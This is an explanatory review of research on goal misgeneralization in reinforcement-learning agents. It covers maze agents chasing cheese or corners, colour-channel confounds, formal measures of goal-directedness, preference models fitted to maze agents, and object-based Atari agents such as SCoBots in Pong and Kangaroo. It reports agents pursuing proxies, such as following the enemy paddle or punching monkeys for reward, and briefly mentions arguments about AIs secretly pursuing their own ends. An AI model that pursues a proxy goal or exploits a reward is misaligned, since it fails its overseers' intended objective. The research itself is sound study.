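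A fuller description would therefore be "heads for the top right unless there is cheese close by". This still fits in a sentence, but it describes two goals and a rule for switching between them. How much the cheese's position varied in training also mattered. Networks trained with the cheese only in the corner square, or within the nearest 2 × 2 squares, did not pursue it outside the corner area at all.

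In the game of keys and chests, the proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal of opening chests. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When it was tested on levels where that ratio was reversed, it usually collected every key before opening the last chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines this proxy as an explicit reward for keys as well as chests, and reports that standard training on randomised levels still leads to misgeneralization.

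The agent seems to have learned to pursue things that look like keys, so "collect keys" is not quite accurate either. For most of its training, the two goals were the same. But the game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. Anyone who wanted keys and understood the game would know that they already had these.

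### How a preference for yellow arose

The best-studied case of a misleading name comes from another maze. In Langosco and colleagues' original test, an agent trained on a yellow line chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials. In the 2021 version of the experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Both results suggest that the agents followed colour more than shape.

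Ramanauskas and Şimşek first tried to reproduce the experiment with the line, and found a problem with the test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. Suppose an agent had no preference, went to whichever object it could see, and chose evenly when it could see both or neither. By a rough calculation, it would reach the gem about 65% of the time. The trained agent's 89% is still well above that, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it would be if the baseline were 50%.

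They therefore built simpler mazes. Every maze was 5 × 5 squares, and the objects were equally visible and had pure colours. An agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They measured competence by episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96.

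Their explanation is that yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line appears in two of the network's three colour grids, or channels, and an agent can find it using either one. Both work equally well in training, so which one an agent relies on can depend on chance. The table lists what an agent could detect in each channel against a black background.

| Objects in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
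|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Blue line and yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that relies on the green channel and must choose between a red line and a yellow gem can detect only the gem, so it goes there. An observer would conclude that the agent prefers yellow things to lines. If the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, the agent detects both and may go to the line because its shape is familiar. The same observer would then conclude that the agent prefers lines to yellow things. An agent that relies on the red channel would do the opposite in each test.

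The first 100 agents only partly fit this account. Most strongly preferred the gem to a red line, and several had no preference. Many chose the line when it was green, while others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, the agents preferred the gem, and some became less competent. The account explains why changing the line from red to green could change the choice, but it also implies that some agents should have preferred the red line.

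Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textured backgrounds were responsible, because their colours were unevenly spread across the three channels and could make an object easier to detect in one channel than another. They trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When choosing between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

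If the channel determines the choice, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer yellow gems to red lines, and they generally did. Across the 100 agents, one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, which was less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about both colour and shape.

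Another result remains unexplained. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line, visible in only one channel, on a black background. They expected these agents to have no reason to choose by colour. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, both visible in the red channel, the agents split roughly evenly between them. The choice of channel therefore explains much of the apparent preference for yellow, but not all of it.

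Nor do agents trained from pixels always favour colour. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to influence their agents' choices more strongly.

### What changes with the random seed

The agents that made opposite choices between a green line and a yellow gem differed only in the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and the levels it trained on. Their training reward would not have revealed the difference in their choices. A test with a red line would also have missed much of this difference, because most of the agents chose the gem over the red line.

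To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three channels, so the agents could solve the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and competence.

Some agents were outliers. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when the lines were pure red, green or blue, but went readily to purple ones. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one. One had no colour preference and was competent in every test.

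The researchers found these outliers by searching through many measurements, which will always turn up some extreme values. But random variation in the test levels cannot easily explain a strong preference, because with 1,000 levels per test, the standard error of an agent's choice rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. One agent's slight preferences among three colours formed a cycle, which the researchers dismissed as a probable statistical artefact.

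Small studies will usually miss outliers this rare. If one training run in 500 produces a particular kind of agent, a study of 10 agents has about a 2% chance of including one, and a study of 100 has about an 18% chance. A study that trains a single agent can show that a proxy is possible, but not how common it is.

Some proxies learned by pixel-trained agents are less sensitive to the seed. The failure in CoinRun appeared with two training methods, and Shah and colleagues' result is an average over ten seeds. The difference probably arises because moving right was much easier to learn than any alternative in CoinRun, while the red and green channels were almost equally good for finding a yellow line. If so, a proxy varies between seeds when neither of two features has a clear advantage, whether or not the features are concepts.

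In an agent with semantic representations, an encoder that represents yellow as a single feature would remove the tie between the red and green channels. But it could leave a tie between "yellow" and "line", and different seeds might then produce agents with different concept-level proxies. Semantic perception is therefore more likely to make proxies easier to name than to make them stable across seeds. A fair comparison with agents trained from pixels would need many seeds for both.

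### What a name has to predict

These experiments show that people can name the proxies of agents that have no semantic input. Being able to name a proxy is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that semantic representations produce goal-like proxies. A better measure is how well the name predicts the agent's choices in tests other than the ones that suggested it. When the wall became permeable, "move right" predicted what the agent did and "go to the wall" did not. "Prefers yellow" failed to predict the choices of many agents when the line was green.

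A pixel-trained agent's proxy matches a human concept only as far as the two happened to coincide in the training images, as with the keys on the screen. If an agent has semantic perception that already separates objects by kind and colour, the names people choose for its proxies should still fit in a wider range of tests. The pixel experiments do not test this prediction because they include no such agents.

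Small mazes also limit what the colour experiments can show. Real images rarely contain colours that fill one or two channels and leave the others empty, so the confusion over yellow may not occur outside simple games. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that their simplified mazes may have been too uniform for the agents to learn any meaningful generalisation. They expect more complex agents with vision to show real preferences for colour or shape, even if these agents did not. Repeating the experiment with hundreds of copies of a frontier model would be infeasible, so it is unknown how common such outliers are among large models. Because the seed changed both the starting weights and the training levels, the results cannot show which made one agent prefer the line and another the gem.

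## Tests of whether a learned preference is coherent and lasting

Researchers have developed several formal measures of how well a supposed goal predicts an agent's behaviour. Some compare the goal with other explanations of the agent's movements. Others give each object a score and check whether the scores predict the agent's choices between them. Repeating the choice test after further training also shows whether a preference lasts.

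### Goals against fixed rules

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to calculate whether a system is better described as an agent, which optimises something, or as a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who contrasts explaining a thing by its physics with treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. Physics explains a falling stone better, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a network that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights, even if the network only reacts to the current position.

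To apply the test, an observer lists possible reward functions *R* and possible devices *d*, and gives each a prior weight *w*. The agent's trajectory *τ* is the record of what it observed and did. The two explanations give it these probabilities:

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *w*(*R*) *p*(*τ* | *R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *w*(*d*) *p*(*τ* | *d*)

If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

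*P*(agent | *τ*) = *p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) / (*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) + *p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*)).

Each agent in the list takes a best action with probability 1 − *ε* and otherwise takes some other action by mistake. The calculation averages over all values of *ε*.

Orseau and colleagues demonstrated the test on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could choose its next action using only its last action and the kind of cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, its path was far more probable under the device explanation. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts a wall-follower's path more accurately than the assumption that it wants to avoid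 walls.

The result also depends on what kinds of agent the observer considers possible. In one trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. When the observer assumed that each agent had a single fixed goal, the device explanation was better. When the observer allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation became overwhelmingly better. The result for the maze agent that usually headed for the corner but went after nearby cheese could also depend on whether the observer allows goal changes.

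Langosco and colleagues built this test into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They count a policy's behaviour in a new situation as goal-directed if *p*<sub>agent</sub> exceeds *p*<sub>device</sub> on average for its trajectories there. They checked the definition on four scripted behaviours in a 20 × 20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means a better prediction.

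| Scripted behaviour | −log *p*<sub>agent</sub> | −log *p*<sub>device</sub> | *P*(agent given *τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The third behaviour imitates a capability failure. The policy has memorised one route and moves at random unless it crosses that route. The test classes it as a non-agent, with a probability of 0.0674 of being an agent, although the rounded logarithms in the table would give about 0.05. The second behaviour is goal misgeneralization, and the test classes it as an agent just as confidently as the fourth. The second and fourth behaviours earn different amounts of reward, and the same calculation can show which square best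 explains each trajectory.

Langosco and colleagues scripted the behaviours and included the correct squares in the list of possible goals, so the experiment shows that the definition works when the observer already has good candidates. They acknowledge that choosing a useful set of possible rewards is generally hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. They did not run the test on their CoinRun agent, which might not have passed, because a device that keeps moving right and jumps at obstacles could predict the agent's movements about as well as a reward for being far to the right.

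A system that perceives concepts could still fail these tests. The devices in the grid received concepts such as "wall" and "red" as input, so a short rule could describe following a wall. A rule for the same behaviour written in terms of raw pixels would be far longer. Concepts therefore simplify descriptions of reflexes as well as goals. For example, "step towards whatever is red" is about as short as "wants to reach red things".

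### How much better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without a list of devices and compare a goal with random guessing. They ask how well an imperfect optimiser of that goal predicts the system's actions. If *π*<sub>*β*</sub> is an optimiser with a degree of rationality *β*, and each decision has *k* possible actions, the score for one decision is

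max<sub>*β*</sub> average of [ln *π*<sub>*β*</sub>(action) − ln(1/*k*)].

The terms in brackets are summed over a series of decisions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The optimiser that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

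The goal that best predicts a policy can be narrower than the goal it was optimal for. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid and measured how goal-directed optimal policies were. The policies scored lower for the actual reward, since a larger target is easier to reach by luck. But they still scored highly for some narrower goal, because they always went to the nearest target squares.

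The score also depends on where the observer measures it. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would receive the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would keep predicting behaviour after conditions change, but they leave a measure of this to future work. Such a measure would in effect include a test that separates the two kinds of goal.

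### Scores for pairs of objects

When the possible goals are objects, an observer can offer the agent two at a time and record which it reaches first. If the choices are coherent, one score *s* for each object should be enough to predict them:

*P*(A over B) = sigmoid(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Suppose objects A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The agent should choose A over B, and B over C, with probability sigmoid(1) = 0.73, and A over C with probability sigmoid(2) = 0.88. The third probability follows from the first two, so it can be used to test the model. An agent that chose A over C only 60% of the time would still rank the objects in a consistent order, but no set of scores would fit all three choice rates exactly.

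A cycle is a more serious failure. Suppose the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. Then *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>, *s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>C</sub> and *s*<sub>C</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub> would each have to equal 1, which is impossible because the three differences always add up to 0. Any ranking of A, B and C contradicts at least one of the three preferences.

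With 24 objects, only 24 scores must account for choices in 276 pairs, so good predictions are not guaranteed. Researchers can estimate the scores from some pairs and use them to predict the others, which avoids rewarding a model for fitting noise.

### The preferences of maze agents

To test the coherence of their maze agents, Brown and Young first trained 12 agents on one goal each. Each goal was an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) made 12 possible goals. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Later, they trained 190 more agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

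For the tests, the researchers added one colour, green, and two shapes that had never been goals. Every agent faced all 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each. Training had not rewarded a consistent ranking of these objects. The researchers estimated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

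Agents that learned to see from reward alone can therefore have fairly coherent preferences, so coherence is not a distinctive sign of semantic perception. Brown and Young did not test agents with pretrained encoders, so it is unknown whether those would be more coherent. The held-out pairs were also fairly similar to the rest. Each object appeared in 23 pairs, so the scores for both objects in a held-out pair were usually based on many other choices.

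A consistent ranking can also reflect what an agent detects most easily. Black objects, for example, were the same colour as the maze walls. If that made them harder for the agents to see, they would lose most of their contests and receive low scores regardless of the agents' preferences, because the scores don't separate preference from visibility.

Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or shape. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour did, with cross having the strongest effect and black the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The claim that agents generalise by shape is therefore true on average but would have been wrong about the second agent.

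In the two-stage agents, preferences learned in the first stage lasted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross valued crosses, but it also still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not prefer blue objects and diamonds as strongly. The pattern held across the two-stage agents when the researchers compared each one with similar agents whose first goal had a different colour or shape. Agents trained on more colours and shapes also pursued more kinds of object.

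An old preference could also block a new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Since it already pursued red things, it had less need to learn about the cross. Some agents' rewards did not drop when the goal changed, because the agents already pursued a feature of the new goal. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal that accompanies it. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably when the two goals shared a feature, but it had no strong effect when they shared none.

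In the two-stage runs without distractors, each maze contained only the new goal, so an agent that still preferred blue diamonds lost no reward. The old preferences survived 3 million steps of training that did not penalize them, which is weaker evidence of stability than surviving training designed to remove them.

Each agent was also trained with only one random seed. Brown and Young suggest that the many combinations of goals play a similar role to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages over many agents, but not for individual cases such as the red-diamond agent, because agents in the earlier colour experiments could differ sharply when only the seed changed. All the agents used the same network design and training method in the same kind of maze. The researchers attribute the influence of shape to a known bias of the convolutional networks they used, so agents with a different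 design might favour colour.

### From training history to preference

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed a model called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training goals. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the real network with ten latent variables, collected in a vector *w*. If the vector *φ* lists an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the others, the object's value is

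*v* = *φ* · *Sw*.

The saliency matrix *S* determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature. It can also make training on one feature change the value of another. An agent in a maze with a single object reaches it with probability sigmoid(*v*), so training raises *v* for the current goal. A bonus for random behaviour, with weight *τ*, prevents the value from rising for ever. The rate of change of *w* is

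(1 − *τv*) sigmoid(*v*) (1 − sigmoid(*v*)) *S*<sup>T</sup>*φ*,

which becomes zero when *v* = 1/*τ*. If training continues until then, the final variables are

*w* = *w*<sub>0</sub> + [(1/*τ* − *φ* · *Sw*<sub>0</sub>) / ‖*S*<sup>T</sup>*φ*‖²] *S*<sup>T</sup>*φ*,

where *w*<sub>0</sub> holds the variables at the start of the stage. The numerator is the shortfall between the goal's current value and its target value. In geometric terms, all the settings of *w* that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training moves *w* to the nearest point on it. Mathematicians call this a projection. Each new stage makes the smallest change to *w* that is sufficient for the new goal.

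An invented example with two features shows what saliency does. Let the features be shape and colour, in that order, with saliencies of 2 and 1, so that *S* = diag(2, 1). The agent starts with *w*<sub>0</sub> = (0, 0), the goal is *φ* = (1, 1), and the target value is 2. Then *S*<sup>T</sup>*φ* = (2, 1) and its squared length is 5, which gives

*w* = (2/5) × (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4).

An object with the goal's shape and a different colour is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. An object with the goal's colour and a different shape is worth 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If offered both, the agent would choose the matching shape with probability sigmoid(1.2) = 0.77, ignoring trials in which it reaches neither. The values differ by a factor of four, although the saliencies differ by a factor of two, because saliency affects both how much *w* changes and how *w* is converted into value.

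If the saliencies are swapped, the same colour is worth 1.6 and the same shape 0.4. An observer would now describe the agent as pursuing a colour, although the training levels and the reward have not changed, so perception determines the proxy in this model. With equal saliencies, both features would be worth 1, and the observer would have no single dominant concept to name.

Brown and Young trained every network from random starting weights, so extending this to pretrained encoders is an inference. It is plausible in the simple case where a frozen encoder feeds a single linear layer that scores objects. Each training step that raises the goal's score then changes another object's score in proportion to the overlap between their encodings, so an encoder that devotes more of its output to shape would favour proxies based on shape. Researchers could test this by training agents on the same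 goal with two different encoders and comparing the agents' choices.

A second invented example reproduces the persistence and blocking. Its features are red, diamond and cross, each with a saliency of 1, and the target value is again 2. The table lists each feature's value after training.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
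| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the first stage of training, on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 1. The formula splits the additional 1 it needs equally between red and cross, so red becomes stronger and cross ends at half the value it would otherwise have. Diamond keeps its value because the second goal does not involve it. Reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross.

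Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers, most of them entries in the saliency matrix, to all 298 agents. The fitted strengths were about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, which explains why the red-cross agent favoured shape and the red-diamond agent favoured colour. They measured error by comparing the predicted and observed rates at which agents reached each object or neither. The next table gives the average error for several models, where 0 is perfect.

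| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| Both stages, with no effect of one feature on another | 0.177 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Separate feature values fitted to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
| Separate object scores fitted to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which supports the finding that early preferences persist. Ignoring the order of the stages makes almost no difference, so the effects of order are real but account for little of the overall variation. The last two rows use each agent's own choices and show the best that models of those kinds could do. The gap between them shows that an object's value was not just the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, so describing colours and shapes separately misses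 some of what these agents preferred.

When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model also predicted the choices of two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half that of uniform guessing. It therefore predicted some of the persistence even though the data used to fit it contained no examples of it.

### Whether coherence lies in the agent or the description

In each of these tests, the observer chose what could count as a goal. Orseau and colleagues listed four balloons as possible goals, Langosco and colleagues listed squares, and Brown and Young described objects by colour and shape. So the coherence these tests find might come from the observer's description more than from the agent.

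McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that any deterministic policy, meaning one that always does the same thing after the same history, is the only optimal policy for some environment and some definition of success. There are usually many such combinations of environment and definition. Even a system that runs in circles is optimal if success means making exactly those moves. McGregor and colleagues say their work calls into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle.

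Orseau and colleagues accept that the result of their test depends on the observer. This need not be a defect on Dennett's view, which holds that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps to predict it. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that several attributions can then be equally valid, so a score for goal-directedness measures how well a system fits a modelling framework rather than a property of the system itself.

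A related dispute is about what goals are. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, contrasts goal realism with goal reductionism. Roughly, goal realists think a goal is a distinct thing inside a system that drives its behaviour, while goal reductionists think talk of goals summarises patterns in behaviour and the simpler processes that produce them. The essay mainly disputes the argument that training will probably produce AIs that secretly pursue their own ends, because there are more possible goals of that kind than benign ones. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still thought counting possible goals could work after the essay's main criticism.

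Realists and reductionists about goals interpret the claim about semantic representations differently. For a realist, an agent that perceives concepts might have a component that represents "red things" as its goal, and researchers would try to find it. For a reductionist, the claim is that a short description such as "goes to red things" will accurately predict such an agent's behaviour in many situations. The reductionist version is weaker, but researchers can test it without settling what a goal is.

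Testing predictions on held-out cases is the best reply to the worry that an observer can always invent a goal. A goal that consists of making exactly the moves already observed cannot predict moves in a new maze, so a contrived description gains no advantage when the observer has to state the goal before predicting new choices. Brown and Young's scores passed such a test, and their model passed a harder one by predicting agents' preferences from their training history alone. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result in another way, by measuring goal-directedness towards outcomes, such as the mouse's final position, and excluding the actions themselves. They concede that the result still depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures, and that a low score may only mean that the observer overlooked the right one.

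Held-out prediction cannot distinguish between goals that predict the same behaviour in every test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer can see everything relevant and design new environments, and the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They did not hold for the maze agents either, which sometimes reached neither object.

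Scores for pairs of objects also cannot show whether an agent is pursuing a goal or responding to a cue. An agent that plans a route to every cross and one that steps towards anything cross-shaped receive the same scores if they reach the same objects equally often.

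## Agents given objects and relations instead of pixels

The most direct way to test the effect of semantic perception is to give an agent a list of named objects and their positions instead of pixels. Any proxy it learns should then be a rule about things people can name. Most experiments of this kind use Atari games, because software can read the objects from the game's memory.

### From objects to a decision tree

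Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a layer that passes on only concepts people understand, so the later layers have nothing else to base a decision on. A SCoBot chooses each action in three steps:

1. The object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their kind, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous positions.
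2. The relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions to these objects, such as the speed of one object or the vertical distance between two.
3. The action selector chooses an action from the resulting numbers.

The researchers first trained the action selector, a small neural network, on 20 million frames of each game. They then used an algorithm called VIPER to distil the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steered right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. Anyone can trace such a decision, and can also delete a concept and retrain the agent without it.

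Even with these restrictions, SCoBots scored about as well across nine games as agents trained from pixels with the same reinforcement learning method, and scored better in several.

### The enemy's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

When Delfosse and colleagues inspected the tree for Pong, they found that it chose moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the enemy's paddle is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames played by a random player, the correlation between the height of the ball and that of the enemy's paddle was 99.6% (Pearson), 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall). An agent that stays level with the enemy will therefore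 usually be level with the ball too. The researchers suggest that the agent relied on the enemy's paddle because its position is more reliable than that of the ball, which flickers on the screen.

Agents trained from pixels also depended on the enemy's paddle. When the researchers made the enemy invisible while it kept playing, both these agents and SCoBots fell to the level of random play. The pixel-trained agents' importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's decision, did not reveal this dependence. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have concluded that the agents were watching everything a good player should watch.

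The researchers then removed the enemy from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which could play with the enemy visible or hidden. Their success with a hidden enemy was expected, since an agent that never receives the enemy's position gets the same kind of input either way. But the new agents also did as well in ordinary Pong, with an average score of 17.5 against 17.2 for agents with the full set of concepts, so they did not need the enemy's position to play well. As a second remedy, the researchers gave agents extra reward for keeping their paddle near the ball's height, and these agents did not rely on the enemy either.

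### Whether the agent wanted to follow the enemy

The proxy "stay level with the enemy" is easy to name, but the phrase could describe either a goal or a cue. The table compares this proxy with the rule a good player would follow.

| Version of Pong | "Stay level with the ball" | "Stay level with the enemy" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Returns the ball | Returns the ball |
| Enemy hidden | Returns the ball | Has nothing to follow |
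| Enemy frozen while the ball approaches | Returns the ball | Waits level with the frozen paddle and often misses |

Hiding the enemy shows that the agent needed it, but not why. The agent may have been trying to stay level with the enemy, or using the enemy's position to locate the ball. In either case, it could end up playing at random once the enemy was hidden. Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment, but random play is a capability failure. In CoinRun, by contrast, the end of the level was still there after the researchers moved the coin, so the agent could reach it competently.

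Freezing the enemy tests whether the agent follows the ball or the enemy, because the enemy is still visible but no longer shows where the ball is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes how to do this. A cell in the game's memory holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that value shows the ball moving towards the agent, the software overwrites the enemy's height with its previous value, so the enemy's paddle stays still.

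Five of the six kinds of pixel-trained agent did badly in this version. For example, the score of an agent trained with proximal policy optimization fell from 18 to −15, which is like losing a game 21 to 6. The sixth, IMPALA, has a more complex network, and its score fell only from 9 to 6.

These scores do not show whether the agents followed the enemy competently, because an agent would lose most points whether it waited level with the frozen paddle or moved erratically. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording the distance between the paddles as the ball approaches. If the agent reliably settled level with the frozen paddle, its behaviour would count as goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' weak sense.

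Even that would not settle what the agent intended. Ward and colleagues' test is whether the agent would still line up with the enemy if it were certain to return the ball anyway. An agent that used the enemy only to find the ball would stop lining up with it. The evidence from Pong therefore shows that agents relied on a named cue, but leaves open whether any agent pursued it as a goal.

### Kangaroo and faulty rewards

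SCoBots also revealed a different kind of fault. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more reward over time than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. This behaviour is easy to name and the agents do it competently, but the reward itself favours it, so it is not goal misgeneralization.

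The same cause explains why a pixel-trained agent that had scored over 13,000 points in the ordinary game scored 0 in a version without monkeys or falling coconuts, even though the way to the joey is safe there. Its reward had never given it much reason to learn the climb.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the new SCoBots completed the level. The code calculates this reward from the mother kangaroo's floor and movements, not the joey's position. It rewards the agent for moving left on some floors, right on others, and upwards on all of them. The agents' success therefore does not show that they had learned to value the rescue.

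Rewards written in terms of concepts can go wrong too. In the skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent based on its distance from the next two flags, hoping it would ski between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and the researchers had to add a reward for speed to get it down the slope.

### Games made easier

The researchers who froze the enemy in Pong built HackAtari, a collection of 224 changes to 33 Atari games, to check whether Pong was an isolated case. Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. An agent that fails an easier game probably relied on something the change removed, while failure at a harder game may only reflect a lack of skill.

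The researchers asked people to play 15 of the games to check that the changed versions were easier. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the changed version for 15 minutes each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight per game. Scores were higher on the changed version in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze. Everyone played the changed version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

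Pixel-trained agents got worse in most of the same games. Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopping all the cars cut one agent's score from 34 to less than 1, though IMPALA's rose slightly.

Agents with object-based input withstood colour changes but did much worse after most changes to how a game works. SCoBots held up best, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. The table compares the effects of both kinds of change in Boxing on an agent trained from pixels and on two agents that saw the objects but not the background. One of these two saw each object as it appears on the screen, and the other saw a white box in its place.

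| Version of Boxing | Pixels | Objects as they appear | White boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Player coloured red | −1 | 80 | 96 |
| Boxers' positions swapped | 57 | −53 | −65 |

Object-based input protected agents only from changes that the input left out. Recolouring the player ruined the pixel-trained agent's performance but did not affect the agent that saw white boxes, because the boxes contain no colour. Swapping the boxers' positions hurt both object-based agents more than the pixel-trained one.

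However, a drop in score does not always mean that an agent learned a shortcut. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly, and they warn that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy. For instance, all five kinds of pixel-trained agent tested in *HackAtari* scored 0 on Bank Heist with two police cars. People also did slightly worse, so this result is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the one in Freeway.

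### The same objects in a different format

The two object-based agents in Boxing used OCCAM, which blacks out everything in the image except the objects. An ordinary image network then processes the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* compares four such masks with full pixels and with a plain list of objects and their properties. All the agents used the same learning method and achieved a perfect score in ordinary Pong.

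| Input | Ordinary Pong | Enemy frozen | Enemy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greyscale pixels | 21 | −4 | Not reported |
| Objects as they appear | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| White boxes | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by kind of object | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| A separate image for each kind | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| List of objects and properties | 21 | −21 | −21 |

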